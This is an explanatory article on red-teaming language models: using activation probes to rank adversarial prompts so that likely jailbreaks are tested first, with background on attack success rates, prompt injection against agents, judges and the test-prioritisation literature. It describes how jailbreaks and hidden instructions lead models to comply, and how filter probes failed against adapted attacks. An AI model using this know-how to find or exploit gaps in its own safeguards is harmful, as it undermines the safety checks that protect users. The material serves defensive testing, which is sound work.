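# Using a language model's internal activations to choose which adversarial prompts to test first

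## What problem does ranking adversarial prompts solve?

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it behave unsafely, to find the weakness and fix it. Testers do this with adversarial prompts, which are inputs written by a person or generated by a program to draw out unsafe behaviour. A second language model can now easily produce tens of thousands of variants, but finding out which ones work takes much more work, because someone has to run the model under test (the target model) on each prompt and decide whether the response was unsafe. Testers therefore have to choose which prompts to test. They can pick at random or by intuition, or they can run every prompt just far enough to record the numbers that the target model computes internally while processing it, turn those numbers into a score with a small classifier, and test the highest-scoring prompts first.

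### Rare failures, limited tests

All the prompts a tester could run make up the candidate pool. The testing budget is the number that the tester can afford to run in full and grade, and the base rate is the share of the whole pool that would succeed if someone tested every prompt. ("Succeed" takes the attacker's side: the prompt works and the model fails.)

Suppose the pool holds 50,000 prompts, and 2% of them, or 1,000, would produce a failure. A tester who runs 500 at random should find about 10 failures, give or take six, and leave about 990 in the pool. If a ranking could raise the failure rate among the 500 tested prompts to 10%, the tester would find 50. If only 0.5% of the pool would produce a failure, a tester choosing at random would find two or three on average, and none about one time in twelve. A hurried reader could mistake finding none for evidence of safety.

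Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, likened the simplest kind of red-teaming to finding a needle in a haystack. Published figures suggest that a low single-digit percentage of attempts realistically succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) would read during a task. The contestants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, a little over 3%. The contestants were competing to succeed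 and adapting to what they saw, so a pool of machine-written prompts could easily have a lower success rate.

The failure rate depends heavily on the model. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a wider spread on 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced violations 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. At 44%, 500 random tests would find about 220 failures, so a tester would hardly need help finding them, though they might still want help finding new kinds. Ranking is most useful on well-defended models, where random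 tests find few failures.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce five safe responses and then an unsafe one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced only safe responses in the first run, 790 produced an unsafe one in the second. The second run required generating and grading about 854,000 responses for one small model. Few testers can do this for a whole pool of prompts, so they need to choose which ones to test this heavily.

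### From prompt to response

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a standard layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a component called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result for each token separately. Each component adds its output to the list it received instead of replacing it. The running total carried through the layers is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and token, typically several thousand numbers long.

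After its final layer, the model converts the activation at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The model can process the whole prompt in one pass because all the tokens are known in advance, but it needs a new pass for every token of the response. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an agent may go through several rounds of tool use. Testing a prompt therefore usually takes far more computation than just processing it.

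A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency with refusal training, in which they train the model further, on examples or with rewards, to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on the balance between the two. Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't give it a fixed rule, so the model still answers some wordings of them.

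A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker as usually starting with a plain harmful request and transforming it, for instance by adding text or changing its form, while still seeking the same thing. Not every adversarial prompt is a jailbreak. The hidden instructions in the agent contest often requested actions that would be innocent in another setting, such as marking an email as read, which did harm because the user had not asked for it and needed to see that email.

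### Who decides that a response is unsafe

The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response is unsafe. For Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge takes the original request and the response and returns a one or a zero. The attack success rate is the share of tested prompts whose responses the judge marks unsafe. It matches the base rate, on average, only when the tester draws prompts at random. A good ranking raises the attack success rate above the base rate by design, so a high rate in a ranked test does not show that the model is unusually weak.

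Even without ranking, the success rate depends on which attempts the tester counts. Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read a response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 8,648 succeeded, or about 13%, which is four times the success rate across all attempts.

Judging attempts also takes a lot of work, and the judgments are often wrong. That contest used automatic checks to detect whether the agent had taken the harmful action, plus a model that scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three judge models voted on every apparent success from hundreds of thousands of attempts on two Anthropic models. Oathout and colleagues want cyber experts to inspect what a coding agent has built, which is even slower.

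*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The human graders used a five-level scale, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted level three (partial compliance) and above as harmful. The sample made the judges look somewhat worse, because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved labelling effort but left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. On a less selected sample of 200 responses, Broadwater and Broadwater found 80% agreement between their judge and a human. Still, flagged responses are the ones a red team reports. The measured attack success rate can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave rates about 30% apart for the same two models. A classifier trained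 on a judge's labels will also learn the judge's mistakes.

### Reading the outcome before the response exists

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations without changing the model. The tester collects prompts whose outcomes are already known, saves the activation each one produces, and trains the probe to distinguish the prompts that succeeded from the ones that failed. The simplest and most common probes compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A probe scores a new prompt higher the more the prompt's activation resembles those of past successes.

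The end of the prompt is the natural place to look for signs that the model will refuse. In an ordinary chat model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation in the middle of a prompt cannot reflect the words that follow it. Only the activations at the last token can reflect the whole request, and the model uses them to compute the first token of its response. If the model is about to refuse, they should already contain some trace of that.

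Experiments support this, at least for refusal. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt in four open-weight reasoning models. The probes predicted poorly over most of the prompt, then improved sharply near its end. At the first token of the model's reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, depending on the model (guessing gives 50%). A classifier given only the word at that position did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activation. The reasoning that followed seldom changed the outcome.

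*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) reports similar success with a probe on the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was confident enough to make a prediction for 83% of a mixed set of malicious and benign prompts, and those predictions matched the model's behaviour more than 90% of the time. The set was probably easy, because the researchers had told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that only recognised malice would have scored well. Such a probe would be much less useful for ranking a red team's prompts, which are nearly all malicious.

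A model's activations may help predict its behavior better than the text of the prompt alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives partial evidence from a different kind of refusal, where a model either declines a question it cannot answer or makes something up. Probes predicted which it would do 7.4 percentage points more accurately than word statistics from the prompt. For whether an answer would be correct, the gain was about 3 points at most, within the noise. The difference makes sense because refusal depends on the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. A jailbreak's success lies somewhere between the two, since the model must comply and the judge must find the response harmful. Activations read at the prompt are also less informative when much happens afterward. Ashok and May found their probes less accurate on prompts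 that led to longer outputs, and an agent may encounter decisive information only halfway through its task.

Using activations this way requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's internals. With black-box access, a tester sees only outputs. When Casper and colleagues wanted to use activations to pick varied samples from GPT-3, OpenAI's interface did not provide them, so they used a separate text encoder instead. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and anyone has it to an open-weight model. But the models with the lowest base rates of failure, where ranking is most useful, are largely closed, so outside testers cannot read their activations unless the developer lets them.

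### Blocking, explaining and choosing

Developers already use probes to block harmful traffic in deployment because probes add little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with the tens of billions that the model itself performs. But a filter needs a threshold for what to block, and every false alarm turns away a legitimate user. Anthropic says it gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models had, which blocks more harmful requests but also more benign ones.

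Choosing which prompts to test first requires only a ranking, with no cutoff between safe and dangerous prompts, and a false alarm wastes one test. Ranking also needs a different score from filtering. For example, a filter should score a crude request for help with a weapon as dangerous even if the target model refuses it every time. A tester should rank the same request near the bottom, because running it would reveal nothing. The tester needs to predict whether the model's refusal will fail, which a detector of harmful intent doesn't measure.

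Researchers also study activations to explain why a model fails. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding the causes of successful jailbreaks. The method applies only to pairs in which the plain request failed and its jailbreak version succeeded, so it can be used only after the prompts have been tested. Ranking prompts does not require knowing the causes, because a pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies success is useful for choosing tests even if nobody knows what it means. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent tool that uses safety-related directions in a model's activations to prioritize test prompts.

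### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect candidates. The tester gathers prompts from past tests, public datasets, human red-teamers and automatic generators, and removes duplicates. No ranking can find a weakness that no prompt in the pool would expose.

2. Read activations. The tester passes each prompt through the target model once, saves the activations at the end of the prompt, and stops before the model writes anything. For the pool of 50,000 that means 50,000 short passes, with no responses to grade.

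3. Score. A probe turns each saved activation into a priority score, and the tester sorts the pool by it.

4. Test the top. The tester takes as many prompts from the head of the list as the budget allows, generates full responses (several per prompt, if failures are intermittent) and sends them to the judge. A high score is only a reason to look. The finding is the response that the judge marks unsafe.

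5. Learn from the results. The tester adds the new labels, failures and refusals alike, to the probe's training data, retrains it and sorts the remaining prompts again. The developer meanwhile works on the weaknesses. If that changes the target model, its activations change as well, and the tester has to record them afresh and check that the probe still works.

In the first round, the probe in step 3 has nothing to train on, because it needs outcomes that only step 4 produces. Testing 500 random prompts at a base rate of 2% yields about ten successes, which is very little to learn from. Ashok and May often needed fewer than a thousand training examples, but that can still mean several hundred. A tester can instead train the first probe on someone else's data, as devinajain595196 did for a 2025 prototype in *Towards Interpretable Red-Teaming*, but that probe will have learned only from attacks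 other people have already found.

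## Has ranking tests by internal activity worked before?

Software engineers have been ranking tests by a neural network's internal activity for most of a decade, at first mainly for image classifiers. Their problem was much like a red team's, because running a network on one more image takes almost no compute, but someone has to label the image before anyone can tell whether the network got it wrong. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, whose millions of pictures took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label. Testers therefore wanted to start with the images that the network gets wrong. The activation-based methods mostly ranked images badly, and a one-line calculation on the network's output did much better. The results for language models are fewer and harder to interpret.

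### Coverage and surprise

In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's statements that a set of tests runs. Low coverage means that bugs could sit in code nobody has tried. Pei and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore. They counted neurons instead of statements, a neuron being a unit that computes one of the numbers in an activation. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

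$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$.

Suppose a network has ten neurons. Test A activates five of them, test B activates four of the same five, and test C activates three others. A and B together cover 50% of the network, while A and C cover 80%. A tester can rank the tests by their individual coverage, which gives A, B, C, or can keep picking the test that activates the most neurons not yet covered, which gives A, C, B. A tester who uses either method assumes that a test which activates more of the network, or a new part of it, is more likely to expose an error.

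Researchers soon added variants. Boundary coverage counts the neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training, and top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer. Many of these measures were too coarse for ranking. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of 10,000 handwritten-digit images from the MNIST dataset covered every neuron that the full set covered at a threshold of 0.75. The other 9,978 images added no coverage, so they could not be ranked by how much they added. Top-k coverage can't rank individual images, because each one covers exactly k neurons per layer.

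Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2018. It measures how far an input's activations lie from those that the network produced on its training data. One version estimates how common such activations were in training and gives rarer ones a higher score. Another uses distances, and Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_a) - a(x_b) \rVert}$$

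Here $a(x)$ is the input's activation, $x_a$ is the nearest training example in the class the network assigned to $x$, and $x_b$ is the training example nearest to $x_a$ from any other class. The score is high when the input is unlike its assigned class and that class is close to another one.

Surprise measures require a record of activations from the training data, which is manageable for a training set of 60,000 digits but much less so for a language model's. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for just 8,000 queries. They left surprise measures out because computing them over all the training data would have taken too long.

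### Scoring an order of tests

The standard measure of how early an order reveals faults is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. If $k$ of $n$ tests reveal a failure, and these stand at positions $o_1$ to $o_k$ in the order, then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

If two of five tests reveal a failure and they run first and third, APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10, or 0.7. The score ranges from 0.2, when those two tests run last, to 0.8, when they run first and second. Random orders average 0.5.

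Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the best order scores 1 and the worst 0, which turns 0.7 into 0.83. The rescaled APFD equals AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing test is ranked ahead of a randomly chosen passing one. (The example has six such pairs, and the order gets five right.) Byun and colleagues count the failures found so far after each test, add up these counts, and divide by the sum for the best order, which gives 8/9, or 0.89. The same order can therefore score 0.70, 0.83 or 0.89, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable, although the gaps shrink when failures are rare. All three versions also average over the whole list. A red team that can test only 500 of 50,000 prompts cares only about the first 1%, and a high average doesn't guarantee many failures there.

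### The contest with DeepGini

An image classifier ends by giving each possible class a probability. DeepGini, the method that Feng and colleagues proposed, uses only those probabilities:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i} p_i^2$$

Each image's score is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the network's output probabilities would differ. With two classes, an output of 90% and 10% scores 0.18, and an even split scores the maximum, 0.5. People label and examine the highest-scoring images first, on the reasoning that the network is more likely to be wrong when its probabilities are split more evenly. The tester has to run the network on every image to get these scores, so the ranking affects only the order of labeling and examination.

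On the 10,000 digits, with a small network called LeNet-5, DeepGini reached a rescaled APFD of 0.984, compared with 0.658 for both surprise methods and 0.023 to 0.639 for the coverage methods. DeepGini took less than half a second to rank the images, while distance-based surprise took almost 20 minutes. Top-k coverage's score of 0.023 is suspicious. Random ordering should score about 0.5, so a score near zero means that top-k coverage placed almost all the failures last, probably because of a quirk in how the program broke ties.

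Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with their own code. They tested 39 ranking methods on four datasets and trained 100 copies of each model, so that the result would not depend on one lucky training run. Feng and colleagues had included adversarial images, which an algorithm alters just enough to change the network's answer. These gave DeepGini an unfair advantage, because they tend to leave the network nearly undecided, which is what DeepGini detects. Weiss and Tonella instead used inputs with more natural damage, such as blur, noise and misspelt words. In their tests, top-k coverage scored 49.8% on the ordinary digits, about what chance would give.

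The simplest baseline was plain confidence, computed as one minus the highest probability in the output. Each cell in the table gives the APFD in percent, first for ordinary tests and then for a set that also contains damaged inputs.

| Ranking method | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |
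| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Plain confidence | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

DeepGini beat coverage and surprise on every test set, but plain confidence did just as well. DeepGini and confidence had to tie on the film reviews because they rank tests identically when there are only two classes. Surprise was informative, and came within a point of DeepGini on the damaged clothing images. Neuron coverage was worse than chance on all eight test sets. Some of its variants did better, and one reached 70.4 on the damaged digits, but most stayed close to 50.

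Byun and colleagues had found a smaller gap between the two approaches. On four networks that classify digits, distance-based surprise in the last layer scored between 88% and 94%, and a confidence measure between 88% and 95%. Their hardware limited them to the last one or two layers, where activations probably contain much the same information as the output. They also tested a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It outputs two numbers without probabilities, so confidence methods could not rank its tests.

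An activation method is therefore worth using only if it beats an output-based method that needs little computation. Uncertainty is a sign of error in a classifier, but a language model may comply with a highly effective jailbreak without any uncertainty. The probability that the response will open with a refusal is a fairer baseline than uncertainty. The tester can get it from the same pass over the prompt that produces the activations, with no training or labels.

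### Attacks against ordinary questions

Zhou and colleagues ran an early direct test of coverage on jailbreaks. They began with 1,500 ordinary queries and measured neuron coverage at the last token of each. On average across four models, adding 500 paraphrases of ordinary queries raised coverage in the attention layers by about 3%, while adding 500 attack queries raised it by about 15%. In the three larger models, this difference shrank as the response went on, which is another reason to measure at the end of the prompt.

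They then turned coverage into a rule for choosing tests. For each paraphrased query they calculated how much coverage it added to the original 1,500, and they used the average as a threshold. Any query that added more counted as a priority, and any query that added less counted as redundant. They applied the rule to 500 attack queries and 500 paraphrases:

| Model | Attacks marked as priorities | Paraphrases marked as redundant | Average |
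|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 77.6% | 91.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.8% | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 94.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |

The threshold was apparently set using the same 500 paraphrases it was tested on. Because only one number was fitted, this probably inflated the results only slightly.

The bigger problem is that the rule separated attacks from ordinary questions, which is much easier than separating attacks that work from attacks that fail. The attacks came from a public dataset that wraps harmful requests in special templates, while the ordinary queries were everyday questions and instructions. Almost any measure of unusual text should tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues don't describe checking which attacks worked. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no refusal training, so a jailbreak had no refusal to overcome, yet the rule still picked out most of the attacks. It must have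 been responding to the kind of text, at least in those two models.

Almost every prompt in a red team's pool is an attack, so a rule that marks 97.8% of attacks as priorities would select about 48,900 of the 50,000 prompts in the earlier example. If the rule selected prompts without regard to whether they worked, 2% of the selection would succeed, the same rate as in the whole pool.

Their other experiment did count successful jailbreaks. A second model rewrote five known jailbreaks over five rounds, producing 250 new prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one version, each later round started from the rewrite that had added the most coverage, and in the other it started from a random rewrite. The coverage-guided version produced 6, 11, 19, 24 and 32 successes by round, and the random version produced 2, 2, 6, 9 and 12.

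Zhou and colleagues don't say whether these counts are running totals. They probably are, since the guided version would then have gained 6, 5, 8, 5 and 8 successes in successive rounds, a fairly steady rate. If so, 32 of the 250 guided prompts worked (13%), compared with 12 of the 250 random ones (5%). If the counts are separate for each round, the totals are 92 and 31. Either way, the guided version had between two and a half and three times as many successes.

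That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The guided version already led 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage was used to choose any starting points, so some of the lead was probably luck. All the prompts also descended from five originals, and one productive line of descent could account for much of the difference.

### Errors against noise

A better test of coverage would compare inputs that cause a failure with equally odd inputs that don't. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Antidote or Placebo?*, using ordinary language tasks instead of jailbreaks. They took 5,000 texts that a model had handled correctly and made small changes to them, such as typos and substituted words. They called a change an error if it made the model's answer wrong and noise if it left the answer as it was, and they measured how much coverage each kind added to the original set.

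Noise and errors added almost the same amount of coverage. In decoder-only models such as Llama, noise raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and errors by 22.1. Across all measures and model types, errors added only 0.32% more than noise. The reported totals give a similarly small difference of 0.28 percentage points per comparison. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the texts being new to the model, whether or not it got them wrong.

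One result was more hopeful than the average. At the highest threshold, plain neuron coverage in decoder-only models rose by 1.9 points with noise and 4.1 points with errors, a difference unlikely to be chance. Chat models are usually decoder-only, so coverage may contain some information about their failures, but the effect is small and a poor basis for ranking by itself.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the creation of new tests. Random changes produced 1,589 error-causing texts per 10,000. Guiding the changes with three coverage measures together raised this to 2,045, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. (Their introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match their tables.) Plain neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more errors than random changes. These gains are far smaller than those Zhou and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ too much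 for one result to refute the other. Only Ren and colleagues checked whether coverage could distinguish failures from harmless novelty, and they found that it mostly could not.

### Finding failures or measuring accuracy

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) extended the earlier comparison to language models that classify computer code. It used 17 model versions on three tasks: detecting duplicated code, security flaws, and technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). It compared four output-based scores, including DeepGini and plain confidence, with three kinds of surprise, and combined each score with a dozen rules for selecting tests.

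The best score depended on the goal. For finding failures early, plain confidence and the gap between the two most likely classes ranked highest overall. For estimating a model's accuracy from a small sample, two surprise measures ranked highest. An accuracy estimate needs tests that represent the whole pool. Searching for failures deliberately over-samples one part of the pool, so an estimate made from those tests has to correct for that bias.

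Distance-based surprise was an exception. The table shows the typical number of failures among 200 selected tests, using the selection rule that worked best for each kind of score.

| Task | Random choice | Best output-based score | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 41 | 92 | 97 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 103 | 126 |
| Security flaws | 77 | 95 | 82 |

On two of the three tasks, an activation-based score found more failures than any output-based score, with a large lead on technical debt. So activations can contain useful information that the output lacks. But surprise was unreliable. Its results on duplicated code varied about ten times as much as the best output-based score's. On security flaws, surprise combined with the selection rule that had worked best for duplicated code found only 68 failures, fewer than random choice did. A tester without labels would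 not have known whether surprise was helping or doing worse than random choice.

Scoring time mattered less here than it had for the digit classifiers. Running the models and saving their outputs and activations typically took 142 seconds per 1,000 items, and calculating the surprise scores took about three seconds more. With a large model, processing the input takes most of the time, and scoring the activations adds little.

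Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code, because a long piece of generated text has no single set of class probabilities to measure confidence from. A red team has the same problem with a chat model's response.

### Learning from labelled failures

Coverage ranks an input higher when it activates more neurons, and surprise ranks it higher when it is further from the training data. Both rules are fixed in advance and use no record of which inputs failed.

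On the film reviews in Weiss and Tonella's study, neuron coverage scored 26.5, far below chance. Reversing its ranking would have raised the score to 73.5, the same as DeepGini's. On the damaged reviews, the reversed ranking would have scored 69.2, against DeepGini's 68.9. The neurons therefore contained about as much information as the output did, but the rule ranked the tests in the wrong order. On the ordinary digits, reversing the ranking would have raised the score only to 61. Nobody could have known whether to reverse the ranking, or how far to trust it, without some labelled outcomes.

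Neuron coverage counts every neuron equally, whereas a probe learns how much weight to give each activation from prompts with known outcomes. Training gives a positive weight to activations that tend to be high when prompts work and a negative weight to those that tend to be high when prompts fail. Activations that vary for unrelated reasons, such as the topic, should get little weight.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to tell attacks from ordinary queries using the number of active neurons in each layer. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models and several datasets. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it correctly classified 91% of 817 ordinary questions from a dataset it had not trained on. A clustering method that used the same training data but only measured distances to the centre of each group misclassified all 817 as attacks.

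Training a probe requires labeled examples, which take work to produce, and the probe may miss a failure that looks nothing like them. Coverage could still help because it needs no labels and responds to novelty. Ren and colleagues found that coverage correctly ordered sets of tests by their variety in 44 of 56 comparisons, so a tester might use it to avoid selecting tests that are too similar.

What a probe learns depends on how its training examples are labelled. Zhou and colleagues labelled theirs as attacks or ordinary queries, so their classifier learned only to recognise attacks. To rank a red team's pool of prompts, a probe needs examples of both successful and failed attacks on the same target model.

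## How is a prompt's priority computed from a model's activations?

A tester who has examples of successful and failed attacks on the target model can turn them into a scoring rule with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The rule multiplies each number in a prompt's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Most of the tester's decisions are about which activation to read.

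### One pass and a weighted sum

The tester runs the prompt through the target model once, without generating a response, and saves the activation at one chosen layer and token. Call this list of numbers $h$. The probe consists of a list of weights $w$, as long as $h$, and one extra number $b$, the bias. The priority score is

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

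Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used this formula at the last prompt token to predict whether jailbreaks would succeed against five open-weight models. The activations of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, contain 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose $w = (1.2, -0.8)$ and $b = -0.5$:

| Prompt | Activation | $w \cdot h + b$ | Score |
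|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0.33 |
| C | (1, 0.2) | 1.2 − 0.16 − 0.5 = 0.54 | 0.63 |

The tester would run A first, then C, then B. The bias and the sigmoid don't affect this order, because the bias adds the same amount to every prompt's total and the sigmoid always turns a higher total into a higher score. They matter only if the tester wants to read the score as a probability.

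### Fitting the weights

Each training prompt has a label $y$, which is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. (The label has to record success. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that internal scores for harmfulness can rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones.) Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that make this quantity as small as possible over the $N$ training prompts:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

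Each wrong or uncertain prediction by the probe increases the sum. A success adds almost nothing if its score is close to 1 and a lot if its score is close to 0.

Suppose the tester runs the three prompts, and A works while B and C fail. Their losses are 0.20, 0.40 and 1.00, an average of 0.53. C has the largest loss because the probe scored it 0.63 and it failed. To reduce the average, a computer shifts $w$ by a small multiple of $(y - p)h$ for each prompt, and shifts $b$ by the same multiple of $(y - p)$. One fairly large step, ignoring the $\lambda$ term, gives $w = (1.06, -0.92)$ and $b = -0.76$. C's score falls to 0.53 and the average loss to 0.46. A's score also falls, to 0.71, and later steps would have to raise it again. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) repeated such steps 1,000 times over their whole training set.

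The last term, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, penalises large weights. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, some set of weights will nearly always separate the training prompts perfectly, often by exploiting coincidences. The penalty makes that harder, but no single value of $\lambda$ suits every model, because activations vary on different scales. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance of each number in an activation, among examples with the same label, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Testers can rescale the inputs and try several penalties. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety probe built this way, using AUROC on separate validation prompts to choose the penalty.

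A tester could skip the fitting and set $w$ to the average activation of the successes minus the average activation of the failures. This ignores how much each number varies for other reasons, such as the prompt's topic. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between this plain difference and one that corrects for such variation. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing was further from the plain difference than the best direction for changing the model's behaviour. So a number with a large weight in a good probe helps predict the model's failure but may not cause it.

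### Which layer to read

Very early layers seem to be a poor choice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two probes trained to spot harmful requests. At the thresholds set for deployment, the mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and the early-layer probe blocked 21. (Neither blocked any of 300 prompts that an attacker had adapted to get past the defences, so depth did not make them robust.)

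The choice of layer matters less from the middle of the model onward. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in three models and found that a layer 44% of the way through came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one, averaged over three concepts. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got their best results about 75% of the way through a version of GPT-4o. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. On Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 gave 82.3% accuracy and layer 31, the last, gave 81.8%. Unlike these probes, Kirch and colleagues' predicted whether an attack would work, and their accuracy rose slightly with depth.

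If a middle layer is good enough, the tester can stop the computation there, because an activation does not depend on the layers after it. Reaching Sadeghi and Becker's layer in Llama takes 15 of the model's 32 layers, so stopping there would skip about half the computation. But the tester couldn't compare the probe with the probability of a refusal, which requires the final layer. A cautious tester could record activations from every layer for the first few hundred labelled prompts, find the earliest layer that ranks them about as well as the best one, and stop there for the rest of the pool.

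Another option is to average each prompt's activations over every layer, as Kirch and colleagues did for their main probes. This keeps the input at 4,096 numbers and removes the need to choose a layer. The average gives more weight to early layers because the residual stream is a running total, so whatever an early layer adds appears in many of the averaged activations, while the last layer's contribution appears in only one. Averaging also means the model must run through every layer and can't be stopped early. Kirch and colleagues found single-layer probes less robust when used to change the model's behaviour, but this is only weak evidence about which kind ranks prompts better.

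### The last token or all of them

"The last token" can mean the last token of the user's message or the last of the few formatting tokens that follow it and mark the start of the model's reply. A tester can read a chat model's activations at either one. Fomin's probes did better at one or the other depending on the attack. On HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, accuracy was 65% at the last formatting token and 43% at the last message token. On a set of emails containing hidden instructions, it was 29% at the last formatting token and 71% at the last message token.

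A tester can also read every token and pool the results. Let $s_j = w \cdot h_j$ be the probe's output at token $j$, before the bias and the sigmoid. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sets out the usual rules:

- Mean pooling averages $s_j$ over all the tokens.
- Max pooling takes the highest $s_j$.
- A rolling mean averages $s_j$ over short runs of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.
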